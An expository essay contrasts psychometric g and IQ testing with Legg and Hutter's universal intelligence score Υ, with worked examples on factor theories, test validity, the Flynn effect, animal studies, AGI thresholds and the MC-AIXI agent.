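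In *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) reanalysed some of Carroll's data with newer methods. They concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors in most of the data sets, and that almost none of these factors added much to the interpretation of scores once *g* was accounted for. A psychologist who interprets a child's visual processing score separately from the overall score may therefore be inferring a lot from very little information.

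Oppong objects that the samples included no black Africans and that the tests favour abstract and theoretical tasks. The Akan of Ghana have a concept of wisdom, *nyansa*, that covers solving the practical problems of life and reflecting on its principles. Oppong considers Western models limited to the people they describe, not invalid. Factor analysis can't answer this objection by itself, since it can only find abilities that somebody has written a test for.

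### A summary or a cause

McGrew distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor that statisticians extract from test scores, from theoretical *g*, an unidentified mechanism in the brain that might produce that factor. The evidence for psychometric *g* is excellent, but it doesn't establish that such a mechanism exists.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with two comparisons. A factor extracted from the readings of many mediocre thermometers represents temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any of them. It goes up because companies do well. We can't determine from the correlations alone whether *g* is like the temperature or like the index.

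Carroll himself was unsure whether the general factor, *g*, was a real ability. *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence* (Beaujean, 2015) quotes him describing factors as causal elements in test scores. In his example, a test has loadings of 0.6 on a general factor, 0.5 on fluid ability, 0.4 on a verbal factor and 0.3 on induction, and each factor influences the score independently. The squared loadings give the factors' shares of the variance as 36, 25, 16 and 9 per cent, with 14 per cent left over. But McGrew quotes other passages in which Carroll wondered whether *g* was a "mathematical artifact" and wrote that nobody had yet proved it to be a true ability.

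Correlations across people also don't by themselves show what processes occur within a person. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no *g* factor, because there would be no differences to correlate, yet everyone could still reason. Height and weight correlate across people too, but no single organ produces both.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

The oldest explanation is that all mental work draws on a single capacity. Spearman thought of it as a fund of energy in the cortex that specific groups of neurons use for specific tasks. Arthur Jensen, *g*'s best-known later defender, suggested it was the speed or efficiency of neural processing. A person whose brain works faster should then do better on every test, and the tests that depend most on speed should have the highest *g* loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has produced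 no consensus on what the capacity is, how it develops or how it affects test scores.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any such capacity. In his sampling theory, the mind has a great many small processes, and each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 10,000 processes, a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other, and a test score is the sum of the person's strengths in the processes the test uses. The vocabulary test uses a random 64 per cent of the processes, the number series 49 per cent and the block puzzle 36 per cent. The first two tests share about 0.64 × 0.49 = 31 per cent of all the processes. Dividing this share by √(0.64 × 0.49) gives their correlation, 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. The one-factor model gave the same three correlations with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

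Jensen and Hans Eysenck replied that some very narrow tests, which should use few processes, have high *g* loadings. They also pointed out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the tasks seem to overlap heavily, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust.

Van der Maas's own explanation is mutualism, which he adapted from models of species that help each other to grow. A child's vocabulary helps with reasoning, for example, and reasoning helps the child to work out new words. Each ability *i* has its own limit, *K*ᵢ, set by genes and environment, and grows until

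*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + the sum of *M*ᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ over the other abilities *j*

where *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Take three abilities with limits of 12, each helping the others with a strength of 0.2. All three grow to 20, because 12 + 0.2 × (20 + 20) = 20. A child whose first limit is 15.6 instead of 12 ends up with 24, 21 and 21, so a single advantage has spread to the other two abilities. If the three limits vary equally and independently across children, every pair of adult abilities correlates at exactly 0.5, although no common cause was there at the start.

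Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It modifies sampling theory by giving a special role to executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests use these processes, while processes for words or shapes matter only for some. Executive processes also act as a bottleneck. If a person manages the executive part of a problem half the time, they can't solve the problem more than half the time, however good they are with words. This would explain why tests that make heavy demands on working memory tend to have high *g* loadings. In this theory, *g* is a consequence of test performance, not its cause.

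### Evidence from changes over time

The correlations can't show which of these theories is right, because different mechanisms can produce the same table. The sampling example gives exactly the same correlations as the one-factor example. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions also implies exactly the same pattern as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In the example with three abilities, a one-factor model with loadings of about 0.71 would give the same correlations of 0.5. Testing more people or finding a better-fitting factor model wouldn't help, since all the theories fit.

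Mutualism predicts that a good vocabulary now will lead to faster improvement in reasoning later, and that good reasoning will do the same for vocabulary. Investment theory predicts only the effect of reasoning on vocabulary, and a pure *g* theory predicts neither. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who were better at either skill gained more in the other, and the mutualism model fitted the data best.

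This is better evidence than another table of correlations, but it covers only two abilities on two occasions. Something unmeasured, such as a good school, could have raised both abilities at different times. An experiment that trained one ability and checked whether the other improved would be more convincing. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between abilities is often weak, but they argue that their model needs only weak and scattered interactions.

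Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism should produce weak correlations in small children and stronger ones later, whereas the *g* factor seems stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that the theory doesn't make that prediction. The explanations may be partly compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues now favour a network that combines mutualism with sampling and some central processes.

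### School grades and job performance

Test scores can help predict other outcomes even if nobody knows what produces the correlations among them. In 1996, Neisser and colleagues put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.50. Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples with more than 100,000 pupils and estimated 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and restricted samples. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a 2020 estimate of 0.42 for academic success.

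Combining many tests and exams raises the correlation. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and a general factor in their national exam results at 16. Schooling also affects IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points.

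The standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was long 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) lowered it to 0.31, mainly because it corrected differently for the narrower range of scores among people who had been hired.

Employers can usually measure job performance only among the people they hire. If they hire the applicants with the best test scores, employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores did, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 among employees, and the standard deviation of scores is 10 for employees and 15 for applicants. The usual formula then estimates a correlation of 0.36 for all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had applied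 large corrections of this kind to studies that didn't need them. In most studies, the employees took the test after they were hired, so it had not been used to choose them.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that such employees may still be a narrow group, because employers select for education and interview performance, which are related to test scores, and dismiss people who do badly. If the group is narrow, the uncorrected estimate would be too low. The data can't settle this, because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. Dominitz and Manski describe the same kind of gap in polls and medical trials.

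Sackett and colleagues (2024) later looked at more than a hundred studies, all from this century, and estimated a correlation of 0.22. They suggested that changes in the nature of work might be part of the reason.

If test scores and job performance follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of 0.51, someone in the top half on the test has a 67 per cent chance of being in the top half on the job. The chance is 60 per cent with a correlation of 0.31, 57 per cent with 0.22 and 50 per cent with no correlation.

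Scores also predict income, health and length of life, but so do other factors. Oppong quotes Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of 85 data sets, which found that intelligence is one central determinant of socioeconomic success, alongside parental status and school performance.

### The Flynn effect

Raw scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Test makers kept the average at 100 by repeatedly making the norms harder, which hid the rise until the political scientist James Flynn documented it in the 1980s. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined data on almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013 and estimated a gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade. At that rate, someone with an average score today would score about 114 on the norms from fifty years ago.

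The gains were uneven. Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002, American children's scores on the Wechsler test rose by about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but by only about two points on arithmetic. Growth in *g* alone wouldn't produce such different gains. In the one-factor example, if everyone's *g* rose by one standard deviation, the average scores on the three tests would rise by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, in proportion to their loadings.

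Researchers have proposed that test scores rose because of better nutrition and health, longer schooling, smaller families and more practice with abstract thinking. In some countries, scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and a later fall among Norwegian conscripts, and the same pattern between brothers in the same family. Brothers have the same parents and differ genetically only by chance, so the causes must include changes in the environment.

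None of this conflicts with the positive manifold, because the average can rise by 20 points without changing people's relative positions. For the same reason, correlations within a generation can't explain why one generation scores higher than another.

### Measurement invariance

To compare generations or other groups, a researcher first has to check that the test relates to the ability in the same way in each. This condition is measurement invariance. In a simple model,

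expected score = intercept + loading × ability

and both the intercept and the loading have to be the same in every group. Suppose that a vocabulary test contains many sailing terms. Children from the coast may then score five points higher than inland children with the same verbal ability. The loading is the same in both groups, but the intercept differs by five points, so the gap in average scores exaggerates or invents a gap in ability. If the loading differs as well, the unfair advantage is larger at some levels of ability than at others.

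Researchers check this by testing first whether the same factors appear in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the intercepts are equal. Comparing averages requires the last step, because a test biased by a constant bonus for one group can still pass the first two. The bonus leaves the correlations within each group unchanged.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) applied these checks to five data sets that showed the Flynn effect and found unequal intercepts. On some of the tests, people from different generations would get different scores even if their underlying abilities, as estimated by the factor model, were the same. So the rise in scores can't be entirely a rise in *g* or in the broad abilities. Part of it may come from familiarity with certain kinds of question, and part from real improvement in narrower skills.

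If invariance holds, a difference in scores between groups reflects a difference in whatever the test measures. Invariance doesn't explain that difference, which could come from schooling, health or anything else that affects the ability.

### General factors in mice and primates

Researchers can give many animals of one species the same set of tasks and correlate the results. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) trained 56 mice on five learning tasks with different demands, including finding a hidden platform in water and avoiding an unpleasant stimulus. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in their performance.

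Results for chimpanzees are mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) found no general factor in the scores of 106 chimpanzees. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave many of the same tests to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. They estimated that about half of its variation was heritable.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such work in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They found good evidence for general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that a common factor might have other causes. A bold or hungry animal may do better on every task that offers food, whatever its reasoning ability. Krakauer notes that the dispute over correlation and causation in human studies of *g* now extends to other species. Franck Ramus, in a commentary on the review, objected that it treats *g* as a single thing that evolution must have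 selected, whereas *g* needs no separate evolutionary explanation if it emerges from many abilities that are each useful.

Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) questioned the strength of the evidence. They collected 555 correlations between cognitive tasks within animal species, which averaged only 0.185, compared with about 0.5 in the one-factor example. The true average may be higher, because animal studies are usually small and their tasks often unreliable, which lowers correlations. Factor analysis makes the problem worse because it extracts a leading factor from any table of correlations, even one that is mostly noise.

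To compare species, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) counted published reports of five behaviours, including tool use, innovation and deception, in 62 primate species. After they adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species, species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, and one component accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance.

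A general factor between species doesn't imply one within them. If three monkey species average 10, 20 and 30 points on both a puzzle and a memory task, the species averages correlate perfectly, even when the two scores are unrelated among the individuals of each species. There can also be a strong general factor within every species while the species averages rank differently from task to task.

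Comparisons between species also lack an equivalent of the invariance checks that researchers run on human groups. A task that requires pulling a string may test reasoning in a capuchin monkey and mainly grip in an animal without hands. Even among primates, a low score can mean that the animal didn't see the object well, feared the apparatus or didn't want the food reward.

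## Why a universal score and an IQ score are different quantities

Psychologists already struggle to interpret a monkey's test score, and a machine has even less in common with the people in a norm group. Υ applies to any agent and, like IQ, is a single number for general ability. But the two numbers depend on different things and can rank the same agents in opposite orders, so Υ can't be treated as an IQ with a wider range.

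| | IQ and *g* | Υ |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to exist | a norm group (IQ), or a population whose scores vary (*g*) | one agent |
| Tasks | a sample chosen by psychologists | every computable environment with a total reward of at most 1 |
| Weight of each task | the test maker's scoring rule (IQ), or the correlations in the data (*g*) | 2^(−*K*), fixed in advance |
| What earns points | mostly one-off answers | all reward, including reward earned while learning |
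| Thinking time | often limited | unlimited |
| Scale | position in a group with a mean of 100 | an amount of reward between 0 and 1 |
| Relation to mechanism | many psychologists read *g* as a cause of performance | a total of performances, whatever caused them |
| Calculation | routine | impossible to do exactly |

### One agent or a population

A robot that was the only agent in the world would still have a universal score, Υ. It would have no *g*, because *g* describes how scores vary together across a population. It could have an IQ only if somebody had collected norms from other test-takers.

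If every agent earned 10 per cent more reward in every environment, every universal score Υ would rise by 10 per cent. By contrast, a general improvement in IQ test performance raises the average IQ only until the test makers update their norms and reset it to 100, as they did repeatedly during the Flynn effect.

An absolute score can also be converted into a relative one. If researchers knew the Υ of a thousand people, they could calculate the mean and standard deviation and work out where each person stood. They couldn't convert an IQ score into an absolute one, because an IQ of 130 places someone above about 98 per cent of the norm group without indicating what anyone in that group can do.

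### Which tasks count

Test makers have little use for a question that everyone answers correctly, because it can't separate one person from another and its scores correlate with nothing. Υ includes such tasks, and the simplest of them have the largest weights. Suppose two adults both earn the full reward on tasks with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. On a third task, with a weight of 1/8, one earns 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their totals are 0.86 and 0.76, even though one earned nine times as much reward as the other on the third task. If most adults can master the simplest environments, their Υ scores may lie close together. Their IQ scores would still be spread out, because IQ is scaled to the size of the differences between people.

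The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. The next example uses three tasks with the same weights as before and two agents with different strengths.

| | Task 1 (weight 1/2) | Task 2 (weight 1/4) | Task 3 (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 | 0.40 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.63 |

X leads on the weighted sum because it is much better at the simplest task, while Y leads on the plain mean because it is much better at the other two. X's lead is sensitive to the weights. Each weight here is 50 per cent of the one before, but if it were 57 per cent or more, Y would lead on the weighted sum too.

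To get a *g* score, a psychometrician would give the tasks to many agents and estimate the loadings from the correlations between task scores, rather than use either set of weights. If the loadings were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and scores varied by about the same amount on each task, weighting by the loadings would put Y ahead by 1.28 to 0.42. In another population the loadings might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and X would lead by 0.89 to 0.73. The weights behind *g* therefore depend on which agents take the tests, while the weights in Υ depend on the reference machine.

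Different cultures emphasise different mental abilities, and Legg and Hutter think it may be impossible to compare people's intelligence in a truly objective way, partly because somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. They note that their own formula raises the same question. Υ sets the weights without reference to any culture, but people wouldn't necessarily accept those weights for their own purposes. For example, an employer whose work resembled tasks 2 and 3 would hire Y.

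Any single number also hides the pattern of strengths behind it. A third agent that scored 0.75, 0.2 and 0.4 would tie with Y at 0.475, though the two have little in common. Genewein and colleagues note that agents with similar Legg-Hutter scores below the maximum may specialise in mostly different tasks. Psychologists have long had the same problem, which is why David Wechsler wanted his tests to produce a profile of separate scores alongside the IQ. Legg and Hutter's formula produces no such profile, though when they compare tests of machine intelligence they accept that a result could be a list of numbers.

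### One-off answers and learning

Legg and Hutter call most standard intelligence tests "static" because they score what people know and how well they solve one-off problems. Fast learners usually end up knowing more, so a static test partly measures their ability to learn. But it may class a fast learner with little schooling as unintelligent.

In a dynamic test, the tester acts as a teacher, setting a problem, giving feedback on the answer and then setting another. Such tests cost more because they take more of the tester's time, and they leave more room for the tester's bias. Legg and Hutter expect to avoid both problems when testing machines, because a computer can act as the tester.

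The two kinds of test can produce different winners. Suppose two pupils answer five rounds of ten questions. One gets 5 right every time, and the other gets 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10. The first pupil would win a static test in the first round by 5 to 2, but the second would win one in the last round by 10 to 5. Adding up all the rounds puts the second pupil ahead by 30 to 25.

Υ is closest to the last method, since it counts everything an agent earns, including what it earns before it has understood the task. But if the first round had a weight of one half, and each later round had half the weight of the one before, the first pupil would lead by 4.8 to 3.6. Υ also includes environments that reward early success in this way.

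IQ tests often reward speed as well, whereas Υ doesn't depend on how long an agent takes to think. Wechsler's adult test, for example, includes symbol search, in which people check rows of symbols under a time limit.

### A cause or a total

Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor that "runs through all types of performance". Legg and Hutter quote this definition with approval because it treats intelligence as a general ability rather than a particular skill. They add that one can estimate such an ability by measuring many kinds of performance.

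*g* is a factor common to many performances, while Υ is a total of them. If someone does well on both a vocabulary test and a block puzzle, a high *g* might be the reason. This is a real explanation, and it could be false, as the rival theories of *g* show. A high Υ can't explain an agent's success, because that success is part of what Υ adds up, just as a football team's league points can't explain why it won its matches.

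Υ doesn't include a theory of what goes on inside an agent. This suits Legg and Hutter, who want to score machines regardless of how they work internally, but someone who wants to know why one pupil finds reading harder than another needs such a theory.

Hutter does connect his theory with particular abilities. His 2016 slides list 18 traits of intelligence and explain how AIXI would have each. For example, pattern recognition and generalisation help AIXI compress its observations, and if a camera supplied those observations and seeing brought more reward, AIXI would learn to see. In the heading, Hutter describes all aspects of intelligence as either built into AIXI or emergent, but he puts a question mark after "all".

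Hutter's list resembles the broad abilities in the CHC model, but the items were chosen for different reasons. Psychologists separate visual processing from memory because people who are good at one are not always equally good at the other. Hutter includes vision because an ideal agent would need it in some environments. Speed is one of Carroll's broad abilities but isn't on Hutter's list, and an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need it.

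### Why 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10

Despite these differences, the two approaches agree about some answers. The rule 2*k* continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and the longer polynomial that Legg and Hutter use as a rival continues it with 58. The rival is easier to understand in the form

2*k* + *c*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4)

with *c* = 2. For each of the first four values of *k*, one of the brackets is 0, so the added part vanishes and the formula gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 whatever *c* is. At *k* = 5 the brackets multiply to 24, so the fifth number is 10 + 24*c*. With *c* = 2 this is 58, and with *c* = 1/24 it is 11. By choosing *c*, one can make any number at all the next in the series.

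The four numbers therefore can't show that 10 is correct, and the test has to rely on Occam's razor. In Legg and Hutter's framework, some environments reward the answer 10 and others reward 58. If the shortest program for those that reward 58 is 30 bits longer, those that reward 10 have about a billion times the weight. An agent that answers 10 earns far more reward on average, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

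Legg points out that Raven's progressive matrices rely on the razor too. In this test, people see a sequence of simple figures, such as a circle in a box followed by a circle with a cross inside, and choose the figure that comes next. The correct choice continues the simplest pattern that explains the figures. John Raven designed the test to depend less on culture and language than other tests did, and it has some of the highest loadings on *g*. People therefore do well on one of the best measures of *g* partly by preferring simple explanations.

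The two approaches still accept 10 for different reasons. Test makers check whether people who answer 10 also tend to do well on the other questions. If good reasoners regularly answered 58, the question would fail this check, and the test makers would have to drop it or reconsider the answer. In the universal theory, 10 would remain the better answer even if every human chose 58, as long as the rule that gives 10 had the shorter program.

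Familiarity also helps people. A child who has learned to count in twos recognises 2, 4, 6, 8 immediately, without comparing it with any polynomial. The item therefore measures schooling as well as reasoning, as psychologists would expect of a test that involves numbers.

### The case against IQ for machines

In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that something is intelligent if and only if it does very well on every established and validated intelligence test for people. They called this approach Psychometric AI, and later added tests of artistic creativity and mechanical skill. Legg and Hutter think such tests work well for people but are probably inadequate for machines.

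One reason is that an IQ score is relative to a norm group. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and new technology keeps changing the distribution. For example, if a norm group of programs averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a new program with 500 points would have an IQ of 775. A few years later the average program might score 500, and updated norms would give the same program an IQ of 100. Test makers could prevent this change by keeping the old norms, but then most new machines would have scores like 775, far outside the range in which the norms are meaningful.

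The content of the tests is another difficulty. Remembering digits and doing arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. The modern Stanford-Binet covers many kinds of verbal and nonverbal reasoning, but only those that people consider important in humans. A similar bias affects tests on animals. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a test that relied on sight could underrate them.

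Legg and Hutter's most important objection is that IQ testers assume the test-taker is more than a collection of programs for answering IQ questions. Testers rarely need to state this assumption because it is safe with people, and even with apes. But a computer with separate programs for number series, shapes and verbal analogies could get a respectable IQ and be useless at everything else.

The positive manifold explains why the assumption matters. If two tests correlate at 0.56, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on the first will average about 1.1 above it on the second, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's general ability from an hour of puzzles. But that correlation was measured in people. We can't use it to predict how a machine built for the first test would do on the second, and the machine's score on the first test doesn't settle the question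 either. Adding more tests makes cheating harder, but Legg and Hutter reply that somebody still has to decide which tests to add, which was the original problem.

### The psychometrician's answer

A psychometrician can reply that nobody has ever measured any agent's Υ, so it has no known reliability, no norms and no record of predicting anything. IQ tests have all of these, at least for people. Legg and Hutter themselves describe standard intelligence tests as among the most stable and reliable in psychology, and note that test makers check them for years before release.

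Legg and Hutter list repeatability and predictive power among the properties of a good test for people, but neither has its own heading in their assessment of Υ. Instead of prediction, they ask whether a high score is meaningful. They answer that an agent with a high Υ must do well in most simple environments and many moderately complex ones, which would make it a powerful piece of technology. This follows from the formula, so it isn't a prediction that could turn out wrong.

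They also compare tests and definitions of machine intelligence on 12 criteria, including validity. In his slides, Hutter credits Υ with meeting all of them except practicality.

Their defence is that Υ is a definition, not a test. This answers the complaint about reliability well, because only measurements have measurement error. But it means that IQ tests should be compared with practical tests based on Υ, which would need to pass the same checks as any other test. Norms are a smaller problem, because researchers could collect them by giving such a test to enough people.

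The lack of a predictive record is a more serious objection, but it applies to both measures when the subject is a machine. IQ correlates with school grades in pupils, but there is no comparable evidence for computers, and it isn't obvious what a computer's IQ score ought to predict. Legg and Hutter mention the same difficulty with animals. They point out that if success meant having the most offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

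For machines, usefulness to people is an obvious candidate. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance in all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to work in ours, and they suggest that the tasks could be limited to those of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would remove many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer version would keep all the tasks but give more weight to those of human interest. Either way, somebody has to decide what interests people, and the score would then have some of the human-centred content that Legg and Hutter objected to in IQ tests.

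### What counts as the agent

Before scoring an agent, we have to decide what counts as part of the agent. The rules of an IQ test require the person to work alone, without a phone. The examiner then compares the result with those of people of the same age, so a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old can both have an IQ of 100, though the adult would answer many more questions correctly on the same test.

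Υ is not adjusted for age. It scores a rule for choosing actions, and that rule includes what a person has already learned. A ten-year-old and the same person thirty years later are therefore two different agents. The person with a notebook is a third agent, unless one treats the notebook as part of the environment.

The problem is greater with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A model starts as an architecture, the layout of a network with very many adjustable values. Training sets these values, mostly by having the network predict enormous amounts of text. The architecture, the training method and the finished model could each seem to be "the AI".

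Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, give rules for comparing such systems with AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is an architecture together with its training method. The comparison should use the average reward over a whole lifetime, including the period of learning. To assess a finished model, one should compare it with a version of AIXI that has already received the same training data.

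The difference can be large. A system that earns 0.1 per cycle during 900 cycles of training and 0.9 per cycle for the next 100 has a lifetime average of 0.18, but someone who tested only the finished model would record 0.9. Comparing that 0.9 with the lifetime average of an untrained AIXI would be misleading, because AIXI's average includes the cycles it spends learning, while the 0.9 leaves out the system's training.

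Even in a fair comparison, AIXI may not do best on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised method, such as a large network trained in the usual way, may do better there. They say that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set of tasks becomes broader, if it has all the training data. We can't tell from the guarantee how broad the set has to be.

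### A threshold at the human median

Genewein and colleagues also define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with people, as a system with roughly the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They take the idea of a continuous scale with AIXI at the end from the Legg-Hutter score, but they say they don't use the score literally, and they don't set a value of Υ at which AGI begins. Such a value would be of little use at present, because nobody knows the Υ of any human being.

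The median is a norm, like the 100 on an IQ scale, but the AGI threshold is harder to reach than an IQ of 100. In an IQ score, strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that was three standard deviations above average on half the tests and three below on the other half would score about 100, but it wouldn't be an AGI, because it would fall below the median on too many tasks. Strengths can also make up for weaknesses in Υ, which is how agent X scored higher despite doing poorly on two of the three tasks.

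If ten tasks were unrelated, only about 1 person in 100 would be above the median on at least nine of them. The positive manifold raises this share, but the share would stay below half unless the tasks correlated perfectly. Many people with an IQ of 100 would therefore not meet this standard. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are, despite being weak at others.

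A human standard also changes over time, as better education and technology make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with individual people today. For ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

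Fixing the date keeps the standard stable, just as keeping an old set of IQ norms does, but no one can run the comparison, because it would take ten years and a workforce the size of a large corporation. Researchers can already check whether a program beats every human at chess, but Genewein and colleagues regard designing a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

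## Simulated agents scored on computable versions of the universal measure

No program can compute AIXI's choices or any agent's Υ, so to run an experiment, researchers have to replace each impossible step with one a computer can finish. To approximate AIXI, they use a smaller set of hypotheses in place of the set of all programs and search only some of the possible futures. To approximate Υ, they use a random sample of environments instead of summing over all of them.

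### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXI*tl* limits programs to *l* bits and *t* steps per cycle, but it still runs a huge number of them. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXI*tl* considers only programs that provably never overestimate the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

The time needed per cycle is roughly 2^*l* × *t*, so each extra bit of program length doubles it. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so a computer running 10¹⁸ of them a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes such algorithms as impractical in general, although brute-force search is feasible in tiny domains.

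The forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* argues that AIXI*tl* would not be an ideal agent even if somebody built one, for reasons other than speed. The obvious way to place it in the world is to connect its output to motors, but it then has no way to modify itself, which leads to failures.

### How MC-AIXI learns

Veness and colleagues built an agent now known as MC-AIXI, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They replaced both the learning part of the AIXI equation (the weighted sum over programs) and the planning part (the alternating sums and maxima).

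MC-AIXI learns by encoding its history of actions, observations and rewards as a string of bits and predicting each bit of the next observation and reward from the bits just before it. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which are rules for how many previous bits to use. One small tree uses only the last bit if that bit was a 1, and the last two if it was a 0. This gives three contexts, each with its own probability that the next bit is a 1.

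MC-AIXI estimates these probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context so far, the probability of another 1 is

(*b* + 1/2) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

After three 1s and one 0, for example, it is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

Each tree also has a starting weight, which is higher for simpler trees. A tree's code has a 1 wherever the tree branches and a 0 wherever it stops, and a code of *n* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*n*). If trees can use up to the last three bits, the tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. The tree that uses no past bits has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. This weighting imitates the universal prior, but uses the length of a tree's code instead of the length of a program.

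There are 26 trees that look at most three bits back and 458,330 that look at most five bits back. In the experiments, MC-AIXI looked as many as 96 bits back, so it couldn't have updated the trees one at a time. Context tree weighting, which other researchers had developed for data compression, computes the exact average over all the trees. At each point in the largest tree, the method stores a running average of two options, stopping there or looking one bit further back. A new bit changes only the averages along one path, so the work grows in proportion to the depth, not the number of trees.

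The agent gains this speed by giving up universality. For example, no tree of limited depth can express the rule for generating the digits of π, though a short program can. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

### How MC-AIXI plans

Exact planning is too slow even in small worlds. In one of the test mazes, the agent has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, so looking eight cycles ahead involves 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible futures, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI therefore planned from a sample, usually of 500 futures.

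The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which was already successful in programs for the board game Go. MC-AIXI repeatedly draws an imaginary future from its learned model and records how much reward each first action led to. To decide which action to explore next in an imagined situation, it picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + *C* × √(ln *T* / *n*)

Here the average reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, *T* is the number of times the search has visited the situation, *n* is the number of times it has tried this action there, and *C* controls how much it explores. Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has tried one action 80 times with an average reward of 0.6, and another 20 times with an average of 0.5. The totals are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action next. With unlimited samples, it would converge on the same choice as exact planning over the same number of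 cycles.

### What MC-AIXI learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine problems without giving it the rules. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. If the agent listens once and opens the indicated door, it loses a further 6.5 points on average. If it listens twice and gets the same answer, opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average. A good player therefore keeps listening until it is confident enough to open a door.

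With enough experience and search, MC-AIXI came close to the best possible performance on eight of the problems. The computation required varied a great deal. These are some of the figures for a workstation with two four-core processors.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Imagined futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
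| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

A child would learn noughts and crosses in far fewer than half a million moves, but would already know what a game is.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and the food and ghosts in its line of sight, though smell also gave it a hint of where food was. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so would have increased its reward.

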